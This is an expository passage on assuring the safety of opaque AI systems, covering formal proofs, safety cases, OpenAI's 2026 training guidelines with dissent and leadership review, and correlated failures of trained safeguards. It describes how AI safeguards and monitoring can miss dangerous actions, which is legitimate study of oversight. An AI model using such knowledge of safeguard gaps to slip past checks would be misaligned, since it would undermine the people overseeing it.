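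AI systems were already getting better at finding proofs when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their proposal. They cite one system that proved 56.5 percent of the theorems in a large collection in 2020, and another that proved 82.6 percent in 2022. People had already proved these theorems, so the results are weaker evidence that AI can find the long new proofs the proposal needs.

Safety requirements are often harder to specify than the theorems in that collection, which were already precise statements. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA-synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they operate. Proving that a sequence is harmless to humans would take a formal model of human biology, which nobody has. A program could probably prove that the sequence matches nothing on a list of known pathogens, but a new pathogen would pass that check. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that requirements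 like "don't drive humanity extinct" are hard to specify and suggest starting with clearer ones, such as making it impossible to access a computer without valid credentials.

Some doubts about provable safety predate this proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that any design proven safe would need an infeasible amount of computing. He added that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. The paper also contains the broader suspicion that nobody will be able to prove anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems.

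That last claim seems too strong as a general rule. People have proved important properties of a whole operating-system kernel, seL4, though Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as gargantuan. But seL4's makers wrote the code with the proof in mind. The claim is much more plausible for a large network that nobody built that way. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, which is why they want to replace the network.

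They expect the replacement to perform just as well. They think networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once learning is over, ordinary software could do the same job as efficiently. This is trivially true if the software can be the network itself, written out as a program that multiplies and adds billions of numbers, but such a program is as hard to prove things about as the network. The claim matters only if a much clearer program exists. MIPS has produced one for binary addition, which is much simpler than translation or conversation. For tasks that depend on millions of irregular facts, Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression gives some reason to doubt that a much clearer program exists.

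A system can be perfectly safe even if nobody has proved it safe. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed safety, because if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. But the theorem they cite concerns what follows from a set of assumptions. If a property doesn't follow, some imaginable world fits the assumptions and violates it, but that need not be the real world. A proof might also exist and be too long for anyone to find. They are right that nobody can be certain an unproved system is safe, which matters a great deal if a very capable attacker is looking for a flaw.

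### Putting the evidence into a safety case

No single measure is enough for a large opaque system, so its makers have to combine several. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

A safety case for the lift-door network could be short. The company has tried every combination of sensor readings, so it only has to add evidence that the sensors work, the software running the network is correct, and the safety rules cover everything that matters.

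In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. One reason to write the document before the model is finished is that an accident could happen during training. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to bring up to the standards of aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges with each new level of capability.

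If each of two pumps fails on one flight in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. Engineers can justify multiplying the two rates because they know how the pumps work and can check that they don't share a power supply. Suppose an AI company has two trained safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in a thousand. If they learned from the same data, they may miss the same actions, and together they could still miss close to one in a thousand. Without a functional decomposition, it is hard to know which parts of a system can fail together. Testers can measure the combined rate directly, but n tests without a failure show only that the rate is probably below about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

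According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training, someone from another team must write a dissent to each safety case, in which they look for flaws and estimate the risk separately. The training team must respond. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can stop the training run. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, and experiments to find the root cause of serious misbehaviour. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it released them.

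A dissent is a sensible precaution, because a team that wants to continue its run has a motive to overrate its evidence. The dissenter can expose a bad argument but understands the model no better than anyone else. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. The company acknowledged that its new requirements slow down releases.

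### What it costs to avoid opaque systems

A more drastic policy would be to avoid opaque systems altogether. Some problems don't require them. Zhou and colleagues note that using a complex model is a poor choice when a simple one solves the problem well enough. They also suggest that people can sometimes turn a hard problem into an easy one by accepting less accuracy. Avoiding opaque systems is harder when that accuracy matters.

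Suppose a screening programme screens 1,000 people with tumours each year. A readable set of rules finds 900 of the tumours and a trained network finds 950, so using the rules instead of the network means missing 50 more people a year. But suppose that one year in ten the hospitals buy new scanners, and the network finds only 475 tumours that year before anybody notices the problem. If the rules still work, the network finds 450 more tumours than the rules over the nine good years and 425 fewer in the bad one, a net gain of only 25 in ten years.

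If doctors compare the network's results with their own diagnoses every month, they might discover the problem after one month instead of twelve. The loss would then be about 35 tumours, and the network would be clearly better. The case for avoiding opaque systems therefore depends partly on how well the other measures work and how quickly people can detect and undo a failure. A programme that can't do these checks has a much stronger reason to stay with the rules.

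A third option, often available, is to have an opaque system write a readable program. FunSearch's packing rule came from a language model that nobody can fully explain, but a warehouse can use the rule without the model. This approach keeps much of the benefit of automatic processes and gives people something they can read, test and sometimes prove things about. It works only when a reasonably short program can do the job, and somebody still has to read the program.

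Nobody has a readable system that comes close to language models at conversation, translation and most of the other tasks people now give them. Avoiding opaque processes for these tasks would mean doing without the help, which is a lot to ask when the stakes are low, as with a recipe. The operator of a national power grid might reasonably choose a readable controller even if it wastes 2 percent more electricity. She can plan for the daily expense, but she may have no way to undo the harm from a blackout that leaves hospitals without power for a week.
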